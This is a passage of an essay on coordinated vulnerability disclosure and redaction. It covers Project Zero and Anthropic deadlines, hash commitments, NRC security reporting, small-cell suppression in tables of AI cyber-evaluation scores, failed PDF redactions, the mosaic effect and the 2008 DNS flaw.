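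For more than a decade, the researchers who later formed Project Zero let vendors choose when the details of a flaw would be published. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. A vendor that controls the publication date has little reason to hurry. The team then adopted a fixed deadline of 90 days, after which it would publish the technical details even if the flaw was not fixed. It argues that secrecy protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw, and that attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers.

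By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 reported flaws. Vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of them by the deadline or within a short grace period, and the team had published the other 95 before users could get a fix. The team also reports that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures, and vendors may have sped up for other reasons, but the comparison with the earlier decade suggests that deadlines helped.

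Vendors objected from the start. According to Tech Brew, Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment in 2015, after the team published a Windows flaw before the repair was ready. Apple also complained. In response, Google gave vendors a 14-day grace period if they had already scheduled a repair, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened* describes. The concession was sensible because publishing a flaw two days before a scheduled repair helps attackers and barely benefits the public.

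Project Zero answers the more basic objection, that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users, by arguing that the short-term effect on attackers is neutral. A typical report covers only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and someone able to do the remaining work could usually find another way in. The vendor also tends to fix the flaw soon after missing the deadline. This argument is about skilled attackers, and it is much weaker for a flaw that can be exploited on its own.

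Other organisations still prefer consent. OpenAI normally publishes a flaw that its systems have found in someone else's software only after the vendor or maintainer agrees. This avoids conflict, but it brings back the problem that made Project Zero give up the same approach.

### Early notice

In July 2025 Project Zero began to publish some information about flaws much sooner. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor and product and give the dates of the report and the deadline. It would withhold technical details, demonstration code and anything else it believed would materially help someone find the flaw.

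The reason was a delay like the one Volkswagen had faced. A chip company may write a fix that phone makers then take months to build into their own updates, leaving users exposed in the meantime. With early notice, those other companies know that a fix is coming and that they should ask about it.

Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He reasoned that all complex software has flaws, so announcing one more gives an attacker little. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed mixed feelings, partly because Google competes with many of the companies whose flaws it announces. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's own tracker listed six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a repair. Five were in Google's Android and Pixel products, which eases the concern about competition a little.

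Anthropic's record, by contrast, shows how serious a flaw is once the company has sent the report, but omits the project's name until the disclosure period ends. The difference matters for the invented report, where the product's name seemed too sensitive to publish.

Both positions can be right, depending on the product. An attacker who learns only that Windows has a flaw still has an enormous amount of code to search. If the flaw is in a particular model of industrial controller, the attacker might have only a few small programs to search, and would also learn that the search is worth the effort. Early notice is safest for products that are large, that experts already study closely, and that other companies build into their own.

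### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Both organisations changed their rules in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

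Under the previous rule, a vendor that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the repair. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a repair on day 83, which delayed publication of the details until day 113. The details would now come out on day 90, a week after the repair.

The grace period is gone too. Three exceptions remain: flaws that attackers are already using follow a separate Google policy, the team may publish sooner if someone else has released the details, and a vendor can ask the team to publish. The team may occasionally allow more time for hardware flaws.

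Project Zero blames large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for the change. They help attackers find flaws, which makes it more likely that someone else will discover a flaw during the secret period. They also make it quicker to work backwards from a fix to the flaw. The team now assumes that this takes attackers no time, which it calls an imperfect but reasonable model. If that is right, withholding the details for a month after a fix mostly keeps them from defenders.

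Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change. The company will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and to 45 for the rest. Its full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, applies the new deadlines to flaws reported from 1 January 2027 and allows a 14-day extension if a vendor is making progress. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days after a fix before releasing full technical details.

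The two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect deadlines. Project Zero ignores it, because a serious flaw is no easier for an attacker to find than a minor one. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws. In the simple formula for expected harm, severity raises the loss from an attack, which increases both the danger of leaving a secret flaw unrepaired and the danger of publishing its details before a repair. Severity is therefore a good reason for a vendor to work faster, but not by itself a reason for a researcher to publish sooner.

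Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden switch would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers. They also feared having to fix flaws the team reported before more serious ones reported by others. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers, who are often volunteers, would "burn out and give up". The article also cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

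On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's tracker listed 57 reports from that year with a repair time. Vendors repaired only 19 of those flaws within 30 days, and 36 within 60. If vendors kept the same pace under a 30-day limit, Project Zero would publish the details of two in three flaws before the repair. The shorter limit is meant to make vendors repair flaws faster, and the gradual schedule gives them about a year to do so.

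A long secret period makes less sense as attackers get faster. Their speed also weakens Project Zero's older argument that turning one of its reports into a real attack takes a lot of work. Missed deadlines are now more dangerous than they were in 2019, and the shorter limits will probably cause more of them. Nobody has yet published figures showing whether this added danger outweighs the benefit of a shorter secret period.

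### Proving later what a report left out

When a cut is temporary, readers have to trust that the missing text exists and that nobody will rewrite it before its release. A cryptographic commitment reduces the need for that trust. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one space gives a completely different one.

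1. The author saves the withheld text as a file, *m*, and stops editing it.
2. The author generates a long random value, *r*, and keeps it secret with the file.
3. The author joins the two, computes the hash *h* = *H*(*r* followed by *m*), and prints *h* in the public version.
4. When the danger has passed, the author publishes both *r* and *m*.
5. Any reader can compute the hash of the two together and check that it matches *h*.

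With a good hash function, nobody can recover the text from *h*, so publishing *h* is safe. Nobody can find a different text that gives the same *h* either, so the author cannot later replace the original with a better one.

The random value protects text that someone could guess. Suppose the withheld text is only the name of one of 5,000 products. Without *r*, an attacker could hash all 5,000 names in well under a second and see which one matched. If *r* is 256 bits long, the attacker would have to try every name with each of 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which no computer can do.

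*Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2013), a one-page notice published during the court case, used the basic idea. Under the heading "Historical claim", it gave a hash of the blocked Megamos paper. The court had forbidden the researchers to publish the technical content, and the hash contained none of it. The hash let them prove later what they had written by the summer of 2013. It matches only the exact file, so a reader cannot use it to check an edited version, even one with a single sentence missing.

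Anthropic used commitments on a larger scale when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes of reports and demonstration programs, sorted under headings such as web browsers and cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself once disclosure was complete, no later than 135 days after telling the affected vendor or maintainer.

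Their explanation of the method doesn't mention a random value. This omission probably matters little here, because nobody is likely to guess the exact wording of a long technical report, but it would matter a great deal for a commitment to a score or a name, which is much easier to guess.

Anthropic has since turned the idea into a public ledger. On 2 November 2026 the ledger listed 7,349 entries. Anthropic said it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of those flaws had been repaired. An entry starts as a hash and a date. After Anthropic has sent its report, the entry also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it shows the project and the kind of flaw, and readers can download the file and check it against the hash.

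Each file contains the description, the steps, and a separate hash of the demonstration code instead of the code itself. Anthropic can therefore publish the file and let readers verify it while withholding the code. An author can use the same method to remove some details temporarily and others permanently. The author publishes the steps after the repair and keeps the exact parameters secret, but can still prove to a chosen reviewer which parameters the original contained.

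A commitment does not prove that the flaws are real. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the hidden files "could be empty", so readers need evidence from someone who has seen the flaws. Outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as valid.

The date needs outside support too. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. A hash proves that a text existed on a given day only if someone else saw the hash by then. A printed report with many copies is good evidence of this, as is a dated archive that the author does not control.

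An author might also commit to many results and reveal only the flattering ones. Anthropic guards against this by never deleting a hash. It can still withdraw an entry before revealing it. Outsiders then see the hash, the date and that the entry was withdrawn, but not the file. Some withdrawals are innocent, such as the removal of a duplicate, but readers have to take the company's word for that.

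A hash also doesn't force anyone to publish. Almost three weeks after the dashboard's launch, VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and were still secret. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days in November on serious flaws that were already overdue. The extension may well have been kind to overworked maintainers, but outsiders could complain about the delay only because Anthropic had published both the hashes and a date.

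### The flaw in the invented report

The hypothetical evaluator sends the full description to the manufacturer on day 0 and publishes its report soon afterwards. The manufacturer expects to finish a repair by day 90. The evaluator allows another 60 days before it releases the steps, because the product runs at industrial sites, where operators may have to stop equipment to install the repair.

| When | What becomes public | What stays out |
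|---|---|---|
| First publication | The model found one serious, unreported flaw in a commercial product; a hash of the full description | Product, kind of flaw, steps, working code |
| Repair, expected on day 90 | Product, kind of flaw, instructions for installing the repair | Steps, working code |
| 60 days after the repair | The full description and the random value | Working code |

Publishing the method would cause an expected $10 million a year in harm across 200 exposed sites, according to the earlier estimate, or about $830,000 a month. If 150 sites have installed the repair by day 150, 50 remain exposed and the expected harm falls to about $210,000 a month. The true figure is probably lower, because an attacker could by then have found the flaw by studying the repair. The evaluator never releases the working code, since the description is enough for other researchers to check the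 finding.

If the manufacturer missed day 90, Project Zero would publish everything. The evaluator has reason to be more cautious, because one method works at all 200 sites and nobody can install a repair yet. It can publish the product's name, the kind of flaw and any temporary protection, such as disconnecting the equipment from the internet, but withhold the method's steps. Operators would get most of what they need, but the manufacturer would face less pressure than under full publication, so the evaluator should announce the day-90 release from the start and refuse to negotiate over it.

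Suppose this flaw is one of the four unknown flaws that the model found in ten attempts. The label in the public version could then read:

*Removed here: the description of one flaw, about 900 words. Reason: the manufacturer has not repaired it. We will name the product by day 90 and publish the description 60 days after a repair. One of the four successes in this category depends on it.*

The last sentence lets a sceptical reader set the missing evidence aside and count three successes out of ten. The hash goes directly below the label. The evaluator computes it from the description, a separate hash of the working code and a random value, and gives a copy to an outside archive on the day of publication.

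The public version also omits the full version's list of commercial products on which the evaluator tested the model, because anyone who read it would have only a few products to search for the flaw. The public version gives only the number of products until the repair is out, then restores the list and the flawed product's name on the same day.

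## Grouping results and making them less precise

The public version of the invented report gives the number of commercial products tested but not their names. Organisations can report many security results this way, because an attacker wants details of individual cases and most other readers want the overall results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, has reported on their security mainly in totals for about twenty years.

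Until 2004, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) showed each plant's security results next to its safety results on its website. In March of that year, the agency's commissioners told staff to make no security results public, according to *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (Reyes, 2006), a paper by the NRC's head of operations. The commissioners also asked for a report to Congress with an unclassified version for the public. Congress made this report a legal requirement, including the public version, in 2005.

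The commissioners relaxed the ban slightly in April 2006, when they agreed to release the cover letters of future security inspection reports. Each letter indicates whether inspectors found a problem at the plant and confirms that the plant has corrected it or compensated for it, for example with extra guards, but does not describe the problem (NRC, 2006). The NRC's *Quarterly Plant Inspection Findings* page shows that the same rule still applies.

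### The figures for 2025

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 covers power plants and two factories that process highly enriched uranium.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Security inspections | 162 |
| Findings | 64 |
| Green findings | 57 |
| Findings above green | 0 |
| Violations at the lowest severity level | 5 |
| More serious violations | 2 |
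| Mock-attack inspections | 18 |
| Mock-attack exercises | 33 |

The colours are bands of significance for findings at power plants. Green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. A separate scale of four severity levels applies to the uranium factories and to some violations at power plants, such as deliberate ones. The two most serious entries of the year were rated on this second scale, so anyone who looked only at the colours would miss them.

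In a mock attack, a trained team tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough equipment to damage the reactor, while the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC rated 30 of the 33 exercises effective and two ineffective, meaning the plant did not show it could carry out its protective strategy. In the remaining exercise, rated marginal, the attackers pretended to destroy part, but not all, of a set of vital equipment before the guards stopped them.

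The restricted version adds details of every finding and more about the mock attacks. It contains no classified information this time, but in the letter sent to Congress with both versions, the NRC asks the committees to show it only to people who need to know (NRC, 2026).

### What readers can conclude from the totals

The public figures support some useful conclusions. Inspectors placed 62 of the 64 findings in the lowest category of one scale or the other. Power plants most often fell short of the rules on cybersecurity, which accounted for 41 of their 61 findings.

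Grouped results say little about any particular plant. When the NRC asked for comments on its openness, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, asked in its *Public Comment* (2008) what a resident worried about the Indian Point plant could learn from a report that did not name it. In 2025, a resident near an inspected plant would learn the rough probability that it had an ineffective exercise. The one mock attack at a uranium factory produced no findings, so both ineffective exercises took place at power plants. The NRC inspected 17 power plants in this way, so one or two of them (6 or 12 per cent) had an ineffective exercise.

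It is also hard to tell whether security is improving. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023 gave 168 findings from 184 inspections, or 0.91 per inspection. By 2025 the rate had dropped to 0.40. The NRC attributes much of the latest fall to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to its June 2025 instruction that inspectors check only the minimum number of items its procedures require. Plants may have become more secure, or inspectors may have checked less, and readers cannot tell which from the totals. The NRC could make the years comparable by publishing the number of items checked, which would reveal nothing about any plant.

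Combining results from several years can also hide a trend. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, noticed that an earlier report had combined three years of mock attacks into 10 findings from 66 inspections. UCS (2008) pointed out that six findings in the first year, three in the second and one in the third would suggest improvement, while the reverse order would suggest decline. Hiding an industry-wide trend had no security benefit, because the trend does not show an attacker which plant is weak. The NRC now charts the number of ineffective exercises each year.

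That chart shows a weakness in the bands. There were eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, and all of them resulted in green findings. The restricted version may contain good reasons for each rating, but a reader who sees "very low security significance" would be unlikely to guess that the label can cover a plant that did poorly against a mock attack.

### The dispute over what to withhold

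The NRC's reasons for withholding details appear in two staff papers. Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, applied a new standard that the commissioners had ordered that May. Staff had previously withheld information if it would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". The new standard covered information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to a terrorist. Inspection reports and performance assessments met it because they might offer insights into a plant's security programme.

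His 2006 paper gives a better reason, quoting NRC guidance on protected information. A weakness that one plant has corrected may still exist, undiscovered, at another, so a repair at the inspected plant doesn't always make the details safe to release. Publishing a method that works at 200 industrial sites poses the same problem.

Staffing was also a factor. Reyes expected about 160 reactor security inspection reports a year. Publishing cover letters would require the equivalent of one extra full-time employee, while publishing redacted reports would require about six. He also thought the redacted reports would be of marginal value because so much of the text would have to be removed.

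UCS accepted that less security information could be public after September 2001, but argued that the NRC had gone much too far. Plants must immediately correct a problem or compensate for it. If the compensating measures work, an attacker gains little from learning about the problem, so the NRC's reluctance to publish suggested that it doubted its own safeguards. UCS also argued that secrecy protects badly run plants from investors and the public, who would otherwise press them to improve.

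UCS suspected that the commissioners had imposed the 2004 blackout to avoid bad press from mock attacks, which were about to resume, but it offered no direct evidence of that motive. It had stronger evidence that companies were applying the rules inconsistently. In December 2007 the NRC publicly asked plant operators five questions about whether their guards stayed attentive. Exelon made all its answers public, while the Tennessee Valley Authority kept its entire reply secret, and UCS observed that both could hardly be applying the rules correctly.

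The clearest case of over-withholding concerns fire protection rather than security inspections. To save staff time, the 2004 guidance told staff to keep incoming fire protection documents private until someone asked for them, even though most were expected to contain nothing sensitive. UCS's *Senseless Deprivation* complained that the NRC had withheld hundreds of these documents without reviewing them, although the plants' owners had not asked for secrecy.

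NRC staff later tried to move closer to the critics' position. Borchardt (2008), in *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, proposed naming the plants with security findings and giving the colour and general area of each finding. Staff would release this information only if it exposed no weakness, could not help anyone plan or carry out an attack, and concerned a problem the plant had already corrected or compensated for. Industry representatives thought the existing balance was reasonable.

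The commissioners ruled on the proposal in January 2009. The next month POGO said that staff had been "voted down" on a security transparency issue, probably this one. Public reports still omit the names. The NRC's online summary of plant performance distinguishes green security findings from those above green, but it doesn't separate white, yellow and red.

The staff proposal was a sensible compromise. The NRC's best argument is about methods, but publishing a plant's name and the colour of a corrected finding reveals no method. UCS pointed to a precedent from 2002, when the NRC's website showed that the Vermont Yankee plant had a yellow finding for weaknesses in its "response strategy". Residents learned from the entry that something serious had gone wrong, but not exactly what the weaknesses were.

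### Less precise places, numbers and categories

An organisation can also keep each result separate but state it less precisely. For example, under the 2004 guidance, the NRC releases low-resolution layouts of nuclear plant sites, which show roughly what people can see from outside, but withholds drawings that mark equipment, doorways and stairs. It publishes a plant's coordinates because these are easy to find elsewhere, but usually withholds data on nearby pipelines, following the Department of Transportation.

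Staff can delay releasing information as well as make it less precise. Reyes describes withholding the news that important safety equipment is out of service until the equipment is back in service. By then the news is of little use to an attacker, but it is still almost as useful to someone studying the plant's record.

Numbers, especially small ones, are harder to make less precise without misleading readers. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example rounds every count of solved tasks to the nearest five. The total of 37 becomes 35, which is harmless. But the two successful network intrusions become zero, so readers would wrongly conclude that the model cannot break into a network. The three solved tasks on industrial control systems become five, although there were only four such tasks.

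Evaluators can report a range instead of an exact count. For example, they could write that the model solved "at least half" of the industrial-control tasks, which is true but doesn't reveal the number. The range should be no wider than the danger requires, because a very wide range can be true but uninformative.

Bands such as the NRC's colours are ranges whose names imply a judgement. The evaluator should set the boundaries before seeing any results, since otherwise it could move one to put an awkward score in a milder band. It also has to watch for scores near a boundary. If "high" began at 75 per cent, solving three tasks out of four would count as high, but solving two would not. Readers need the number of tasks to see how easily the label could change.

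A very broad band can hide the distinction that matters most. In 2023 the NRC reported two security findings above green. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the findings were white, meaning low to moderate significance, or red.

### Rules for small groups

Leaving out which company had which result doesn't hide the results if the group is very small. The NRC's 2025 report gives a total of three violations at the two uranium factories and names both companies. Each company can subtract its own violations from three to find the other's. This probably did no harm, since all three violations were at the lowest severity level, but the same table would have exposed a serious one.

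Statistical offices meet this problem whenever they publish figures about businesses or people. The simplest solution is a minimum cell size. A cell is one entry in a table, and the office publishes it only if

N ≥ m

where N is the number of contributors to the cell and m is the minimum. The minimum has to be at least three, because with two contributors each can work out the other's figure. Many organisations choose a higher number.

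Counting contributors is not enough if one of them accounts for nearly everything. Let X be the total for a cell, and x₁, x₂ and so on the contributions in order of size, starting with the largest. Under a dominance rule, the office hides the cell if

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k / 100) × X

With n = 1 and k = 75, for example, the (n, k) dominance rule hides any total if a single contributor supplies more than 75 per cent of it.

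The p-percent rule tests how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. The best-placed is normally the second largest, who can subtract its own contribution from the total and treat the rest as an estimate of the largest. The estimate is too high by whatever the smaller contributors supplied. The office hides the cell if that error is too small:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

Suppose an evaluator finds 100 flaws in the products of five manufacturers, distributed 50, 46, 2, 1 and 1, and wants to publish only the total. The total meets a minimum of three contributors. It also passes the dominance rule with n = 1 and k = 75, because the largest contributor has half the flaws. But the second manufacturer can subtract its own 46 flaws from 100 and estimate that the largest has 54, which is 8 per cent too high. The p-percent rule with p = 10 would block publication of the total,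 because the error of 4 is less than 10 per cent of 50. A dominance rule for the two largest contributors could also block it, but would not directly measure how accurately one manufacturer can estimate another's count.

These rules suit reports whose numbers come from companies, sites or people, because they protect whoever is behind a number. They are a poor reason to change a table of AI test scores, since test tasks have no privacy to protect. A minimum of five would hide the row on industrial control systems, which has only four tasks, but the evaluator needs a security reason to hide it.

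### Why hiding one row fails

Suppose the developer persuades the evaluator that the industrial-control result would attract attackers. The evaluator deletes that row and leaves the rest of the table unchanged.

| Task category | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 20 | 17 |
| Finding known flaws | 16 | 11 |
| Finding unknown flaws | 10 | 4 |
| Industrial control systems | hidden | hidden |
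| Multi-step network intrusion | 10 | 2 |
| All tasks | 60 | 37 |

The visible rows add up to 56 tasks, 34 of them solved. Anyone can quickly subtract these from the totals of 60 and 37 to find that the missing row had 4 tasks, 3 of them solved. Recovering a hidden figure by subtraction is called differencing. The deletion even helps an attacker slightly by showing which result the evaluator considered dangerous.

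The evaluator cannot remove the total, because 37 out of 60 is the report's main result. The usual remedy is complementary suppression, which means hiding a second figure so that nobody can find the first by subtraction. If the evaluator hides the network-intrusion row too, readers can work out only that the model solved 5 of the 14 tasks in the two rows combined.

It then has to check how much that sum gives away. Suppose readers know that the hidden categories have A and B tasks, and that the model solved s of them in total. The number solved in the first category must lie between

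max(0, s − B) and min(A, s)

Here A is 4, B is 10 and s is 5, so the model could have solved anywhere from none to all four of the industrial-control tasks, and the row is well hidden. If the model had solved 13 of the 14 tasks, the same formula would give a range of 3 to 4, and hiding the second row would have concealed almost nothing.

Choosing the second row to hide involves a trade-off. Few readers would miss the result for explaining code, but anyone who knows how similar models perform on such routine work could guess it fairly well and subtract it. The intrusion score is harder to guess, but it matters more to people who defend networks. Even more information is lost in a table with totals both across and down, because protecting one hidden cell usually requires hiding three others. Even then, readers may find a missing number in an earlier edition or a separate document.

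### What merging conceals

The evaluator could instead merge the two rows and call them "advanced attacks". The table would look complete, with a score of 5 out of 14, or 36 per cent. Readers would have the same information as if both rows were hidden, but they would be more likely to misunderstand it. The model scored 75 per cent on industrial control systems and 20 per cent on network intrusion, but a combined score of 36 per cent suggests that it is mediocre at attacks in general.

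The merged score is an average weighted by the number of tasks:

(4 × 75% + 10 × 20%) / 14 = 36%

Those weights reflect only how many tasks of each sort the evaluator wrote. With ten industrial-control tasks, four intrusion tasks and the same success rates, the merged score would be 59 per cent. Neither figure reflects how much damage an attack would do, and the category with the fewest tasks may matter most to a waterworks.

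The 75 per cent figure is uncertain, since a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes in four attempts runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. If the model were equally good at both categories, at least three of its five successes would fall in industrial control by chance about one time in ten. This uncertainty is a reason to run more tasks, but it does not justify an average that hides a possible warning from the people who would need to act on it.

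### Adding a judgement in words

If the evaluator still has a good reason to merge the rows, it can repair much of the damage by stating its conclusion in words. Below the merged score it might write:

*This average understates the model's results on industrial control systems. We judge that the model could give a skilled attacker meaningful help against such systems. Our confidence is limited because we ran few tasks of this kind.*

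An operator now knows not to be reassured by the average. The evaluator has to check the wording as carefully as the table, because readers can also use it to narrow down the withheld result. "Understates" means that the model solved more than 36 per cent of the industrial-control tasks, so it must have solved two, three or four of them. Revealing that range seems acceptable, since defenders need to know that the result was high and an attacker gains little from the exact count.

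Readers cannot interpret a rating without knowing how inspectors reach it, so UCS asked the NRC to publish its procedure for assigning colours. "Meaningful help" is just as unclear until the evaluator defines it, for example as enabling a person with a stated level of skill to complete an attack step that they could not complete with ordinary tools. The evaluator should set this definition before the test, for the same reason that it sets the boundaries of bands in advance.

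If the developer objects only to the exact score, it may have a security concern that less precise wording can address. If it also wants the judgement removed, it is objecting to the finding itself, and the evaluator should suspect that its real concern is bad publicity.

In this case the evaluator has no good reason to merge anything. Under the earlier tests, the public benefit of the category scores outweighed the risk, so the evaluator publishes the score of three out of four with a warning about the small number of tasks. But if each of the four tasks used a different make of controller, a table by make would show attackers which three to try first. The evaluator should keep that table out of the public version and give each manufacturer its own result.

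## Checking whether removed details can be worked out

After the hypothetical evaluator cuts a product's name from its public version, a reader may still find the name in the file, infer it from the surrounding text, or get it from an older document. The Federal Geographic Data Committee tells agencies to test data again after changing them. For a technical report, this should include asking someone to try to recover the missing details. That person needs to know how earlier public versions failed to hide details.

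### Text that stays in the file

In April 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence admitted that it had mistakenly published secret information about its nuclear-powered submarines (RNZ, *Secret technical data on subs published online*, 2011). Staff had blacked out parts of a safety report, but anyone could copy the text behind the black boxes. According to ITPro's *MoD web blunder leaks nuclear sub secrets*, the ministry had put the report online after anti-nuclear campaigners made a freedom of information request.

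The ministry replaced the file, but the full text had already been in Google's stored copies of web pages for months. The Register's *Redaction FAIL* (2011) found the hidden passages dull and noted their low classification, so the ministry was probably lucky. Channel 4 News' *MoD nuclear sub secret files bungle redaction to retraction* reported that the ministry already had guidelines that would have prevented the error. iTnews' *Brit defence borks redacted document* reported that it made the same mistake six months later, in a document about weaknesses in its radar systems. Testing the finished files would have caught both errors.

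Such mistakes are common. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, examined 11 popular PDF redaction tools and found that two left the redacted text in the document. They also searched millions of public documents, including US court files and government releases, and found more than 6,000 redactions with the text still underneath.

Deleting the text is not always enough either. Most of the tools leave a gap as wide as the deleted text, which narrows down the words that could have been there. Files made with Microsoft Word can reveal more, because the program slightly adjusts the spacing of the words that remain. Bland and colleagues found that a typical Word file leaked about 13 bits of information about a hidden surname. Each bit halves the number of possible answers, so 13 bits are enough to pick one name out of roughly 8,000. They also found over 300 real redactions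 that were vulnerable even though the text was gone.

A hidden word is easiest to work out when it comes from a short list. In simulated redactions of Word files, the researchers could identify a country name from a list of 566 about nine times in ten. A blacked-out product name in a security report is just as exposed if readers know of only a few dozen candidates. Numbers are safer because digits nearly always have the same width, but the size of the gap still shows how many digits were removed. For example, a two-digit score on a ten-task test must be 10, so readers can tell that the model solved every task.

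An author can avoid these problems by deleting the sensitive words from the original document and inserting a fixed-size label before creating the PDF. Turning each page into an image after redaction helps less, because the gap stays roughly the same width. The reviewer should check the exact file that will go online.

### Naming the power companies

Even after details have been fully removed from a file, the remaining context can be enough to identify them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces security standards for the power grid and sends notices of its penalties to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). From 2010, the public versions of these notices described each violation but withheld the company's name. NERC made one exception, for a federal power agency that had disputed whether regulators could fine a federal body. Readers could hardly have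 understood that case without knowing who the violator was.

In 2018 NERC announced a $2.7 million penalty against an unnamed company. According to its notice, a contractor had copied the company's data to its own network and left more than 30,000 records open to the internet for 70 days. SecurityWeek's *US energy firm fined $2.7 million over data security incident* describes how reporters linked this account to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. A security researcher had found a similar exposure of PG&E data in 2016. He said PG&E had made him delete the data and sign an affidavit, and the notice described the same steps.

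The match was imperfect because the researcher had found information on 47,000 devices, and PG&E was still only a suspect. The following year, E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* cited multiple sources who named PG&E. Removing the name from the notice did little to hide the utility, because the notice described an event that had already been in the news. A vaguer account, without the affidavit and the number of days, would have given reporters fewer details to match.

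Editing cannot prevent every identification. When NERC fined another unnamed company $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations, industry sources told reporters that it was Duke Energy, according to E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*.

By then FERC was receiving an unprecedented number of freedom of information requests for the missing names. For each request, its staff considered whether the name, combined with details already public, would help someone plan an attack. They released a few names, for instance where a company might have broken only an administrative rule that no longer applied.

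In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed to swap what they published and what they withheld. FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019) describes a plan in which a public letter would name the company, the standard it had broken and the penalty. A confidential attachment would hold the nature of the violation, the repairs and any remaining weaknesses. NERC would file the notice only after the company had fixed the problem. The staffs accepted that hackers might probe a named company more often, but thought the letter would not reveal which weaknesses to attack. They also expected fewer accidental disclosures than with line-by-line redaction.

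The proposal drew 77 sets of comments, and power companies and their trade bodies raised concerns. In 2020 the staffs issued a second paper, which Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen called "a complete 180", Utility Dive reported. Michael Mabee, a campaigner who sued for the names, says in *FOIA Lawsuit and CIP Violation Database* that NERC has given the public no data from these notices since August 2020. By his count, FERC had released 141 names by March 2024 and refused 1,349.

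The 2019 plan was better than either the old system or the new one. A name and a penalty let customers and investors ask questions, and a company's name alone gives an attacker little. However, the plan could not help with the older notices, because their details are already public and releasing a name now would give an attacker both.

### When harmless pieces combine

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive when combined. In a well-known example from privacy research, a postal code, date of birth and gender are together enough to single out about 87 per cent of Americans. FERC's staff warned of the same effect in penalty notices, where readers might identify a company "through deduction based on seemingly insignificant details".

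The PG&E case shows that the warning was correct, but almost any fact could be the missing piece of some mosaic, and an official who withholds a fact never has to show which mosaic it would complete. The same argument can justify withholding a name because the details are public, or withholding the details because the name is public. An organisation that accepts both uses of the argument without testing them will publish neither the name nor the details.

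Mabee (2025), in *5th Declaration of Michael Mabee*, points out that NERC's website lists power companies and their functions, and that the companies' own websites often describe their sites and how they generate electricity. He calls it "disingenuous" to treat the names of companies that fixed their violations long ago as a greater danger than this public information. His point is strong for a name alone, but less so when an old notice describes a type of weakness that the same company might still have elsewhere.

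Anyone who wants to withhold a detail because of the mosaic effect should therefore have to identify the other pieces, say what they reveal together, and show that a reader could plausibly combine them. The organisation can then remove whichever piece readers need least. In the PG&E notice, that piece might have been the affidavit, which almost nobody needed except people trying to identify the company.

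### The 2008 flaw in the domain name system

The announcement that something works is sometimes the most useful clue to the withheld details. In July 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Microsoft, Cisco, Sun and other vendors released a temporary fix at the same time. Kaminsky withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. He planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August.

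The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July Halvar Flake, the head of a German security firm, published a guess. Dark Reading reported that Kaminsky called it "close". Matasano, another firm, already knew the details and confirmed the guess on its blog. It soon took the post down and apologised, but eWeek noted that a copy was still available through Google.

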